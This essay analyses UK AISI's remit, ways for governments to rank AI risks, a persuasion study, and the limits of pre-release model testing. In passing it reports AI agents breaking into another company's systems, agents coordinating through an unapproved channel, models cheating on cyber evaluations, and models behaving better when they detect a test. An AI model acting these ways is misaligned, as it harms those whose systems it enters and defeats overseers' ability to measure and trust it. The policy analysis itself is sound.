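Discrimination is the real omission from UK AISI's remit, but the body that should deal with it has little money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with remits that touch on AI. One is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose budget is frozen at £17.1 million, about a quarter of the £66 million a year that UK AISI receives. A government that wanted to reduce discrimination quickly might do better to give the Commission a few million pounds than to rewrite the institute's remit. Present harms are therefore a strong argument for public spending, but a rather weaker one for spending the money at the institute.

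### Why safety depends on use

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed dozens of people who work on AI evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations have some value but can't establish whether an AI product is safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions, or choose tests on which it does well. A company may also change a model after the test, and small changes can override its safety features. The Institute also argues that one can't measure safety "in a vacuum". People who test a car engine know roughly how it will be used, whereas a general-purpose model may be used in a search engine, a school or a benefits office.

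The number of mistakes that reach patients depends on how a model is used as well as on its error rate. In a hypothetical case, a model gets 5% of medical questions wrong, and a hospital uses it to draft 10,000 letters, of which 500 contain a mistake. Doctors read every letter and catch 80% of the mistakes, so 100 faulty letters reach patients. After some months the doctors trust the tool more, read faster and catch only 40%, so 300 in every 10,000 get through. A company puts the same model into an app for patients at home, where nobody checks the answers, so all 500 mistakes in 10,000 answers reach someone. If patients also leave out details that a doctor would have mentioned, the error rate might rise to 8%, or 800 mistakes.

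The model test gives 5% throughout. It can't measure how carefully the doctors read, what the patients forget to mention or how either changes with habit. It may also miss unfairness. Patients who write English with difficulty might describe their symptoms more briefly and get worse answers, even if the model treats identical questions identically. This is one way a test could miss effects on minority communities, which the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks current methods are particularly bad at showing.

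Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to deliberate misuse. They argue for email filters over safer models, using the example of *phishing* emails, which trick recipients into opening a harmful link or attachment. The harmful part is on a web page that the model never sees, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

This reasoning has three steps: the harm depends on facts outside the request, the model doesn't know those facts, and refusing every similar request would turn away too many people with legitimate reasons. The last two steps fail for some capabilities. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for complete instructions for spreading a pathogen, so a developer can refuse all such requests and turn away few legitimate users. A model that can break into a defended network is dangerous in nearly any product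 that gives it tools and an internet connection. Protecting the model once also takes less work than protecting thousands of products one by one. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues along these lines that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. They accept that models should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They first listed sexual images of adults without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. Many developers still block all nude images because they can tolerate losing the legitimate ones. Whether a model should refuse therefore often depends on how much harm refusing too much would do, which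 is a lot for emails and little for pathogens.

Their essay also supports frontier testing more than its title suggests. They want *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. One example is finding that a model can automate a complex cyber attack from beginning to end. They want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that finds such an ability may have no way to prevent its misuse and would rather not know. UK AISI's simulated networks come close to what they asked for. By their argument, though, passing such tests does not show that a model is safe in a hospital.

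### Whether the frontier framing suits developers

In an essay written a week after the Bletchley summit, Marsh argued that Britain had sided with groups that were already powerful. In his view, the organisations that worried about catastrophe were well funded, and many had ties to technology companies. Their subject made good headlines, and even hostile coverage tended to repeat the idea of an unstoppable technology. Marsh thought governments should counterbalance these advantages by supporting people who lack them. At his most cynical, he thought companies might use frontier risks to protect their market power, shape regulation and advertise their products.

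He supports this with spending figures. Technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in the previous year, while one of the main funds for civil society groups that work on AI spent roughly €2 million a year on advocacy. The ratio is about 56 to 1, but the larger figure covers a whole industry's lobbying and the smaller one a single fund. The comparison is good evidence that companies have more influence than their critics, but it doesn't show that they spent the money promoting frontier risks.

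*‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an article by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who attacks the idea of a safe frontier model. The article argues that software becomes unsafe when it grows so complex and flexible that no one understands what it should and shouldn't do, so certifying such a model would protect the company more than the public. It draws a comparison with an American peanut producer whose products were certified. When tests found salmonella, the chief executive had staff repeat them until one came back negative, and nine people died.

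However, a claim can be useful to a company and also true. Marsh called some of these risks science fiction in 2023, and in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The break-in embarrassed OpenAI and helped politicians who want compulsory reviews. If developers promoted frontier risks to avoid regulation, that strategy has worked poorly. Marsh accepts that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones, so he and defenders of the British institute disagree mainly about how much attention these risks deserve relative to other harms.

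The salmonella comparison can also support independent testing, since the peanut producer controlled its own tests. A state institute doesn't sell the product it tests, so it has no sales to lose by reporting a positive result.

The charge is more convincing in a narrower form. UK AISI recruits from leading AI companies and depends on them for voluntary access to unreleased models, so its staff may share the industry's sense of what is interesting even if nobody lobbies them. Marsh partly concedes this when he writes that well-meaning technologists will naturally prefer the latest technology to duller harms. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suit companies better than the public or regulators, because companies put performance and their own reputations first. An institute could reduce this bias by letting people from outside the industry help decide what it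 tests, whether its remit is narrow or broad.

### Who decides which risks count

Even if the institute's staff ranked the risks perfectly, someone who lost her benefits because of a faulty algorithm might object that nobody consulted people like her. Her complaint is about legitimacy, and better evidence about pandemics wouldn't resolve it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report of 14 September 2026 gives the complaint some support. According to its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, AI harms are particularly acute for minorities, including Black and minority ethnic people. British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, so the burden falls mainly on users rather than designers. The committee wants a new AI law and a single independent body where people can raise concerns. It also noticed an apparent shift in government policy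 from safety to narrower security concerns, according to Mondaq's summary.

The committee's findings suggest how a security body might overlook certain people, though the committee did not claim that such a body lacks legitimacy. UK AISI develops its scenarios of criminal misuse with the Home Office, the police and national security officials, who often hear about hackers. They won't hear from someone who doesn't know that an algorithm refused her claim, because she won't complain. AISI promises to gather views from society as well as from government when it revises its list of risks, but it also says it can't publish the full scope of its research objectives, which makes the promise hard for outsiders to check.

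Kyle's defence was that the institute should stay out of such questions. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists who are "not politicians – nor should they be", and who don't decide what counts as bias. He has a point, because whether a lender should approve equal shares of two groups or apply one threshold to everybody is a moral and legal question, and most people would rather leave it to Parliament and the courts than to engineers.

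But an engineer can measure the difference in approval rates without deciding which difference is lawful. Leaving bias out is also a political choice, but an elected minister made it and has to defend it in Parliament. By late November the government had not defended it to the human rights committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for replying to the report had passed without any commitments. In September a government spokesperson had answered press questions by praising the country's well-resourced security institute, which no longer works on the discrimination that worries the committee.

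Adding discrimination to the institute's list wouldn't give the people affected much more say, since the same officials would still set the priorities. Marsh suggests citizens' assemblies, and the committee's single body would at least give people somewhere to complain. But Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at the firm Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that one body for every sector might lack specialist knowledge and impose the same approach on hospitals and law firms. The legitimacy argument is therefore a better reason to change how a government chooses its priorities than to enlarge a technical institute.

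### A persuasion study that both sides can claim

In June 2026 researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and two other universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI can out-argue skilled people. They registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

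AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did. It beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who had opposed the proposal under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of humans. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

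To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Its lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed.

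People who favour a frontier focus see this as the system working as intended. Government scientists measured a new ability of the most capable models under controlled conditions, before anyone had proved that it had changed an election. The ability could affect a whole country, and because it is part of the model, any company or foreign state that uses the model gets it.

Supporters of a wider remit can point to the same pages. Slow political influence is the sort of harm that a definition built around weapons and hacking tends to miss. The effect also depended on product design, since a limit on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over the best humans. And whether persuasion is harmful depends on the context. The people who gave to Save the Children may be glad they did, but a fraudster with the same skill could ruin somebody.

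The study has limits that bear on both claims. It tested only text, and its participants had agreed to have the conversation, whereas a voter can leave at any time. The slowed-down AI still matched champion debaters, and a company could run it in a million conversations at once, so limiting its speed wouldn't make it harmless. On balance, the results seem to favour frontier research that takes a broad view of what to measure. Testing the model alone would have revealed its advantage, but finding the source of that advantage required changing how the model was used.

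### Lending expertise to other regulators

An institute could keep its focus on frontier systems and use its skills to help the regulators that deal with everyday harms. *Safety first?* includes a version of this idea, although the Ada Lovelace Institute also wants UK AISI to have legal powers and a remit beyond frontier systems. The paper proposes that UK AISI and well-resourced sectoral regulators develop ways to test products in particular settings. They could start by studying how the government's own AI tools affect the officials who use them.

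In the medical example, the institute would test the model and tell the health regulator which kinds of question it gets wrong. The regulator would watch doctors and patients use the two products and decide how many mistakes are acceptable, so the institute wouldn't have to judge what good care is. The regulator also wouldn't need to hire people who can examine a frontier model in detail.

The institute could probably assign a half-time specialist to each of the 13 or so regulators it would serve. Keeping those people available would be harder. When a developer offers a few weeks' access to an alarming new model, a director will want every good tester on it, and the equality regulator's project will wait. A fixed share of staff time that managers can't reclaim without a minister's consent would protect this work better than a general promise to cooperate.

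Engineers who are good at breaking into networks may know little about how a housing office works. The UK government recognised this early on, when it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* of the need for "technical and sociotechnical expertise". *Sociotechnical* work studies a technology together with the people and organisations around it. The institute's societal resilience researchers already plan interviews, case studies and visits to critical sectors, so they would be natural people to lend.

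Borrowed specialists are of little use to a regulator that can't afford to act on what they find. According to Computer Weekly, regulators told the human rights committee in February 2026 that they needed closer cooperation and more money, and that statutory powers alone would not be enough. If the Equality and Human Rights Commission learns from the institute that a hiring model marks down applicants with certain names, it still has to investigate the employers, and perhaps take some to court, on a budget that hasn't grown.

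## How a state body can rank AI risks

Suppose ministers have a few million pounds to spend on AI risks. They could give the money to the equality regulator, to a team that tests models for biological dangers, or to research on loss of control. To compare such different harms, they need several criteria and some way to combine them. If they only counted past victims, they would never prepare for a harm that hasn't happened yet, and they would never spend anything on discrimination if they looked only at the worst imaginable outcome.

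### Six criteria

*Likelihood* is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. The *size of the loss* includes deaths, injuries, lost money and disrupted services. Officials often convert all of these into pounds to compare them, which means assigning a monetary value to each life lost.

*Irreversibility* means that nobody can undo the harm or its cause. A bank can refund a customer who has lost money to fraud, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. A government that spends too little on fraud this year can correct the mistake next year. It therefore has a reason to act earlier on irreversible risks than on fraud, even if the loss is no larger.

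Who bears the loss also matters. Losing £1,000 does more harm to a household that needed the money for that month's rent. Victims also differ in whether they knew about the risk and chose to take it. A national government has to decide how much weight to give to losses abroad, too.

*Tractability* is how much a given sum of money would reduce a risk. A severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap remedy. *Additionality* is how much the institute's own work would add, which is low where others are already working on the risk, as banks are on fraud.

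### How Britain scores national risks

The British government already compares dangers as different as floods and terrorist attacks. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 95 entries, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

For each risk, the responsible department writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Attacks have no natural frequency, so officials compare the attackers' intent and capability with the vulnerability of their targets, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*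 explains.

Officials score the impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into a single number. Outside experts challenge the results, and each score gets a confidence rating. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
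| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood in the 2026 edition, which makes it one of the most serious risks on the list.

The method works well for floods, which have happened many times, but much less well for risks without a record. A government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires each scenario to rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Nobody has a dataset of AI systems that resisted shutdown for months, and intelligence agencies can hardly gather advance evidence of an accident, because nobody plans it.

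A government can choose the wrong scenario even for a familiar danger. Before 2023 the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, because the government assumed that a plan for influenza would also cover much of the planning needed for other respiratory diseases. After Covid-19 it began to use more varied scenarios. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method, also includes considering a range of scenarios among its principles.

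The bands are also too coarse for very rare and very large losses. Any likelihood below 0.2% scores 1, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. Any event that kills more than 1,000 people scores 5 for deaths, whether it kills 2,000 or 2 million. A single score can also hide how uncertain the estimate is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government put the likelihood of a major digital outage at 1% to over 25%. Large outages have happened, so the range for loss of control would presumably be much wider.

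Fraud and AI do not appear on the matrix because the government classes them as *chronic risks*, which harm a country gradually over years. The matrix covers only *acute* risks, which are sudden events. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss of control. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Treating every AI risk as chronic is hard to defend. The break-in at Hugging Face, which ended the day before the 2026 register came out, was as sudden as an acute risk, though far too small to qualify as one.

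The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks, using literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how the risks affect one another. It gives no scores that could go on the matrix, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for lasting problems. That may be right, but without such scores the government can't use these documents to decide whether another £1 million should go to fraud or to pandemics.

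### Multiplying the criteria

A simple formula combines four of the criteria:

**yearly benefit = probability × loss × share of risk removed × additionality**

Suppose an institute has £3 million a year and can spend all of it on one of three risks. Every figure in the table is invented. The probability is for one year, the loss is what the harm would cost if it happened, and the share of risk removed measures tractability.

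| Risk | Probability | Loss | Share removed | Additionality | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | £5bn | 0.1% | 0.2 | £1m |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | £1trn | 1% | 0.5 | £5m |
| Loss of control, low estimate | 0.001% | £10trn | 0.1% | 0.8 | £0.08m |
| Loss of control, high estimate | 1% | £10trn | 0.1% | 0.8 | £80m |

Fraud is certain to happen, so its probability is 1. But the institute would remove only a thousandth of it, and banks and police would have removed four-fifths of that anyway. The pandemic is unlikely but would be so costly that removing a hundredth of the risk is worth £5 million. On these figures, the fraud project wouldn't repay its £3 million, so a government should compare each project's benefit with its cost as well as rank the projects.

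Loss of control could rank first or last, depending on its yearly probability, which nobody knows. The other inputs multiply to £8 billion, so work on it is worth more than the fraud project if that probability is above 0.0125% (1 in 8,000), and more than the pandemic project if it is above 0.0625% (1 in 1,600). Two officials who agree on how bad losing control would be and how much the institute could do about it could still want to spend the money differently if they disagree about the probability.

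The National Risk Register's scores wouldn't settle their argument. A likelihood score of 1 covers anything below 0.2% over five years, or about 0.04% a year. At the top of that range, the work on loss of control would be worth about £3.2 million, so the same score could mean anything from almost no benefit to three times the benefit of the fraud project.

The share of a risk that the institute can remove deserves as much attention as the risk's probability. If the institute could remove only 0.01% of the loss-of-control risk, a tenth of what the table assumes, the probability would have to be ten times higher to justify the same spending. People argue much more about how likely an AI catastrophe is than about how much £3 million would do to prevent one.

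Engineers can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The researchers at UK AISI who study autonomous systems use *fault tree analysis*, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that breaks an accident down into the failures that must combine to cause it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losing control of a system takes four steps, with yearly chances of 10%, 5%, 20% and 1%. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 0.001%, which is the low estimate in the table.

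But an AI system that manages the first step is probably capable, and so more likely to manage the others. If each later step has a 50% chance once the first has happened, the total is 1.25%, slightly above the high estimate. The whole difference between the two estimates can come from an assumption about how the steps are connected. A fault tree also leaves out any route to disaster that its makers didn't think of, and few people had thought of hundreds of agents coordinating through an unapproved channel. The method is most useful for showing which step to study next.

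### What it is worth to find out

When a decision depends on an unknown number, learning more about the number first can be worthwhile. Suppose experts give the high estimate for loss of control a 5% chance of being right and the low one a 95% chance. Work on loss of control is then worth £4.08 million on average (5% of £80 million plus 95% of £0.08 million). That is less than the £5 million for pandemic work, so the institute should choose pandemic work.

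Suppose the institute could learn the right figure before spending anything. There is a 5% chance that the high figure is right, in which case it would switch to loss of control and gain £80 million. Otherwise it would stay with the pandemic and gain £5 million. Its expected gain is £8.75 million (£4 million plus £4.75 million), which is £3.75 million more than it could expect without knowing the figure. Economists call this difference the *value of perfect information*, and it is the most the institute should pay to learn the figure.

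Real studies are imperfect, and one that identified the right figure 80% of the time, whichever figure was right, would be worth about £2.1 million. The institute would act on a "high" result even though most such results would be false alarms, because acting on the occasional correct one would be worth so much.

Information is valuable here only if it might change the decision. A better estimate of fraud losses is unlikely to do so, because the fraud project's benefit would have to rise fivefold to match the pandemic project's. A study of loss of control would also be worthless if managers couldn't move staff once they had the result. This is a good argument for spending part of an institute's budget on the most uncertain risks, but not for studying them indefinitely.

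However, it isn't obvious what such a study would look like. Lab tests of self-copying don't show how often a model would try to copy itself outside the lab, and incident reports mean little without a count of the tests and deployments that went smoothly. Both kinds of evidence mostly describe today's systems, while the largest losses would come from systems that nobody has built.

### What the formula leaves out

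The formula gives every pound lost the same weight, whoever loses it. A government might decide that losses to poor households should count double, which would raise the fraud project to at most £2 million. Losses from fraud would have to count five times as much to match the pandemic. Such weights at least make the judgement explicit. The National Risk Register instead collects descriptions of how each scenario would affect vulnerable people, alongside the scores.

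Weights don't help much with rights, since a benefit to one person doesn't resolve another person's complaint of discrimination. A state may have to treat some protections as minimum requirements that it meets before it ranks anything.

The ranking also depends on whose losses are counted. The register's scores mainly cover domestic harm, but a £10 trillion loss would exceed several years of Britain's national income, so much of it would have to fall on other countries. If a tenth fell on Britain and ministers ignored the rest, loss of control would need a probability of 0.625% to overtake the pandemic, assuming the pandemic's £1 trillion loss was all British. A purely national ranking therefore undervalues global risks, and every country that uses one will hope that another pays to reduce them.

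The formula also has no separate term for irreversibility. One could raise the loss to allow for it, but the main advantage of avoiding an irreversible harm is that the government can still change its mind later.

The hardest problem is *deep uncertainty*, where people can't agree on the probabilities at all. The 5% and 95% in the example are themselves opinions about which estimate is right. Without them, an institute could reasonably use either of two rules, which give opposite answers here. The first is to choose the option with the best guaranteed result, which is pandemic work, because it brings £5 million whichever estimate is right. The second is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the benefit missed by choosing wrongly. Wrongly choosing pandemic work would miss £75 million, while wrongly choosing work on loss of control would miss just under £5 million, so this rule favours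 loss of control.

Planners often test a policy against several possible futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this because the course of AI is so uncertain. Its five scenarios range from slowing progress to a rapid take-off with severe risks, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). An institute could ask which of its projects would be useful in most of these scenarios.

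*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI systems that automate AI research. It calls for measures that target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. Disease surveillance would meet the second condition because it also detects natural outbreaks. This approach avoids much pointless argument about probabilities. But it favours cheap measures, and some serious risks may require expensive ones that would waste money if the danger never came.

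### A single ranking or a portfolio

An institute that followed the ranking strictly would give all its money to whichever risk came first. In the example, it would spend everything on the pandemic when experts gave the high estimate a 5% chance, but switch it all to loss of control once that chance passed about 6.2%. No sensible director would redirect a whole budget over such a small change in expert opinion.

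Diminishing returns are another reason to spread the money. The first specialists hired to work on a problem usually do the most useful tasks, and later ones add less. Suppose that the first £1 million spent on any of the three risks brings 60% of the benefit of the full £3 million, the second 30% and the third 10%. Each successive million spent on the pandemic risk then brings a benefit of £3 million, £1.5 million and £0.5 million, while the first million spent on loss of control brings about £2.4 million on average. The best plan is to spend £2 million on the pandemic risk and £1 million on loss of control, for a benefit of about £6.9 million, compared with £5 million from spending it all on the pandemic risk.

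Fraud still gets nothing, because the first million spent on it would bring only £0.6 million in benefit. If ministers want the institute to work on fraud, they can set a *minimum share*, a part of the budget that managers can't move elsewhere. Moving the second million from the pandemic to fraud would reduce the total benefit by £0.9 million. Ministers could then debate whether fairness to today's victims, or protection against errors in the estimates, justifies that loss.

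Minimum shares can leave teams too small to do anything useful, for example if 100 people are divided among twenty subjects. Each interest group will also ask for a share, and a share is hard to remove once it exists. For a body whose estimates are this poor, two or three minimum shares, including one for risks that nobody has listed yet, seem better than a strict ranking. But the ranking should still decide where most of the money goes, or the portfolio will reflect who lobbied hardest.

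### The lists that governments chose

Governments have chosen their AI priorities without publishing calculations of this kind. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the American centre's main task as testing models for national security risks. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, has commissioned a study of three areas of risk, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four "systemic risks" that developers who sign it must assess.

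| List | Risks chosen | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's research agenda | Cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that also has harmful uses), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | AISI |
| CAISI's testing | National security risks of frontier models, with published assessments of Chinese models | NIST |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation | The code |
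| Super Intelligence Force's study | Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, model control and accountability | Gold |

All three detailed lists include cyber attacks and biological dangers, which are both plainly matters of national security. The size of the possible loss explains their inclusion well, and so does additionality, since governments hold secret knowledge about attackers and weapons. Likelihood explains it much less well, because the lists put the two risks side by side even though the evidence for AI-assisted hacking is far stronger than the evidence that AI helps anyone make a biological weapon.

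UK AISI's published criteria fit this pattern because they stress severity and national security. They don't mention probability, though the institute does gather views on how prevalent new risks are. They also don't explicitly mention tractability.

These criteria don't easily explain why discrimination is absent. Unfair decisions can be widespread, and AISI's agenda includes other gradual harms, such as overreliance on AI. The fact that equality law already covers discrimination doesn't seem to explain its absence either, because fraud is on the list even though police and banks already deal with it. Politics seems a better explanation. Kyle removed the subject three days after Vice-President Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation. The timing alone doesn't prove a political motive, but the decision came without a published assessment of the risk.

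The purpose of the EU list explains much of its content. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which excludes most ordinary fraud. The code also sets out what companies should do, so its four risks had to be ones a developer could examine in its own model. It has more scope to cover discrimination as a risk than the British agenda does, because the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights and developers must look for systemic risks beyond the four.

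#### CAISI and Chinese models

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give it versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The public sees little of this work. In its list of CAISI news since the centre took that name, NIST names only models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later assessed three other Chinese models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

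There are good reasons to test these models. They are open-weight, so nobody can withdraw them, and CAISI doesn't need permission to publish what it finds, whereas an American company that volunteers an unreleased model will expect some confidentiality. These reasons might explain the choice without political motives.

CAISI's official aims also include serving as the AI industry's main contact in the federal government and using its agreements to give officials a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Knowing how far a rival has got is useful to a government, but it doesn't show how dangerous the rival's models are. Publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones helps American companies, whatever the intention. If CAISI doesn't examine American open-weight models as closely as Chinese ones and publish the results in the same detail,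 commercial interest explains its publications better than risk does.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to report, until mid-February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The study of the three risk areas comes from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, led by David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the Force has also set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure protection, and law enforcement and accountability.

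The three areas are close to what the criteria would suggest. The Force will also look at particular sectors, including energy, finance, transport and agriculture, according to the Hindustan Times. That is a sensible way to estimate losses, since the damage from a cyber attack depends largely on what it hits. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, notes that model control is on the list even though the president doesn't share the widespread fear of AI escaping human control. The summer's incidents probably made the subject hard to leave out.

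The rest of the Force's instructions show political aims more clearly. In his announcement, reprinted in *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) on the conservative news site Townhall, Trump tasks the Force with keeping America in the lead as well as protecting Americans. Its report must cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Clayton connects America's lead to its safety by arguing that "the risk of not being first is high", because adversaries could then create dangers that America would be less able to deal with.

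His argument has some merit for threats from hostile states, because American networks would be more exposed if another country had much better hacking models. But the Hugging Face break-in came from the agents of a leading American company, and being ahead didn't prevent it. A race can also make accidents more likely if companies hurry their safety work. A national lead is a policy, not a risk to rank beside the others. It may lower some of the probabilities in the formula and raise others, and the Force would need to estimate both effects.

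Everyday harms have mostly gone to other bodies. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to deal with foreign states, organised crime and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Giving fraud to prosecutors makes sense on grounds of additionality because, unlike a scientific council, they can bring charges. The Force's report is also supposed to cover civil liberties, but the commissioned study's three areas don't include discrimination or jobs.

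The charter also proposes to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Democrats have questioned whether the Force will produce any concrete protections. A reporting requirement would be one, and it would also give officials some of the incident figures they need to estimate how likely loss of control is.

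## Testing models before release as the main strategy

Most AI safety institutes' first strategy for reducing risk has been to test models before release. A test protects people only if five steps succeed: the institute gets access to the model, it runs a valid test, the test finds something worrying, the developer or a government changes something in response, and the change prevents harm. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time.

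A government test that misses a dangerous ability could be worse than no test, because a developer whose model has passed may release it sooner or guard it less carefully.

### Following one model through the tests

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 and published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The model is long out of date, but the summary covers most of the steps in the chain.

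OpenAI gave the institutes access to o1 for a "limited period" before releasing it on 5 December. The summary doesn't give the number of days. The testers examined the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development by asking it questions, giving it tasks to carry out with software tools, and having scientists watch it work. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the American cyber defence agency helped with the hacking tests, and health and homeland security officials helped with biology. The testers compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge whether it was more capable.

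| Test | Tester | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results on hacking. The lead of ten percentage points in the American test amounts to four challenges, and the institutes warned that small differences might be within the margin of error. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to help it, but noted that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They made no claims about any other version.

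They found that o1 was about as capable overall as the earlier models, except that it solved three more cryptography challenges. They gave their findings to OpenAI before the release and published the summary 13 days after it, without the British results on biology. NIST mentions no change that OpenAI made in response. A developer has little reason to change a model that seems no more dangerous than those already on sale. The chain therefore stopped at the third step. The two governments did learn that the tests had found no cause for alarm in o1, but this was useful only if the tests would have detected a danger.

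### A floor under a model's abilities

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success in a test is stronger evidence than failure. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that its testers gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. An evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

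UK AISI's results from Zero Energy, its hardened simulated network, show that a model's measured ability depends heavily on how long testers let it run. GPT-6 Astra, the slower of the two models that solved the network, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security. If the institute had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded GPT-6 Astra as failing at least half the time. The institute has found more generally that raising the limit on computing power changes which tasks models can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

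Testers can also misjudge how hard their own tests are. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post reported that the institute now wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

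A test result can fail even as a lower bound on a model's capability, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may not have the skill the test was meant to measure, although finding the shortcut may take some skill too.

The floor also applies only to the conditions of the test, and people have to judge what the models could do to other networks. To make Zero Energy run, UK AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. On the other hand, it had none of the forgotten old machines that make many real networks easy to enter.

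### Models that notice the test

Evaluators also want to know how a model tends to behave when nobody has told it to misbehave. This is harder to test than ability, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it does in ordinary use.

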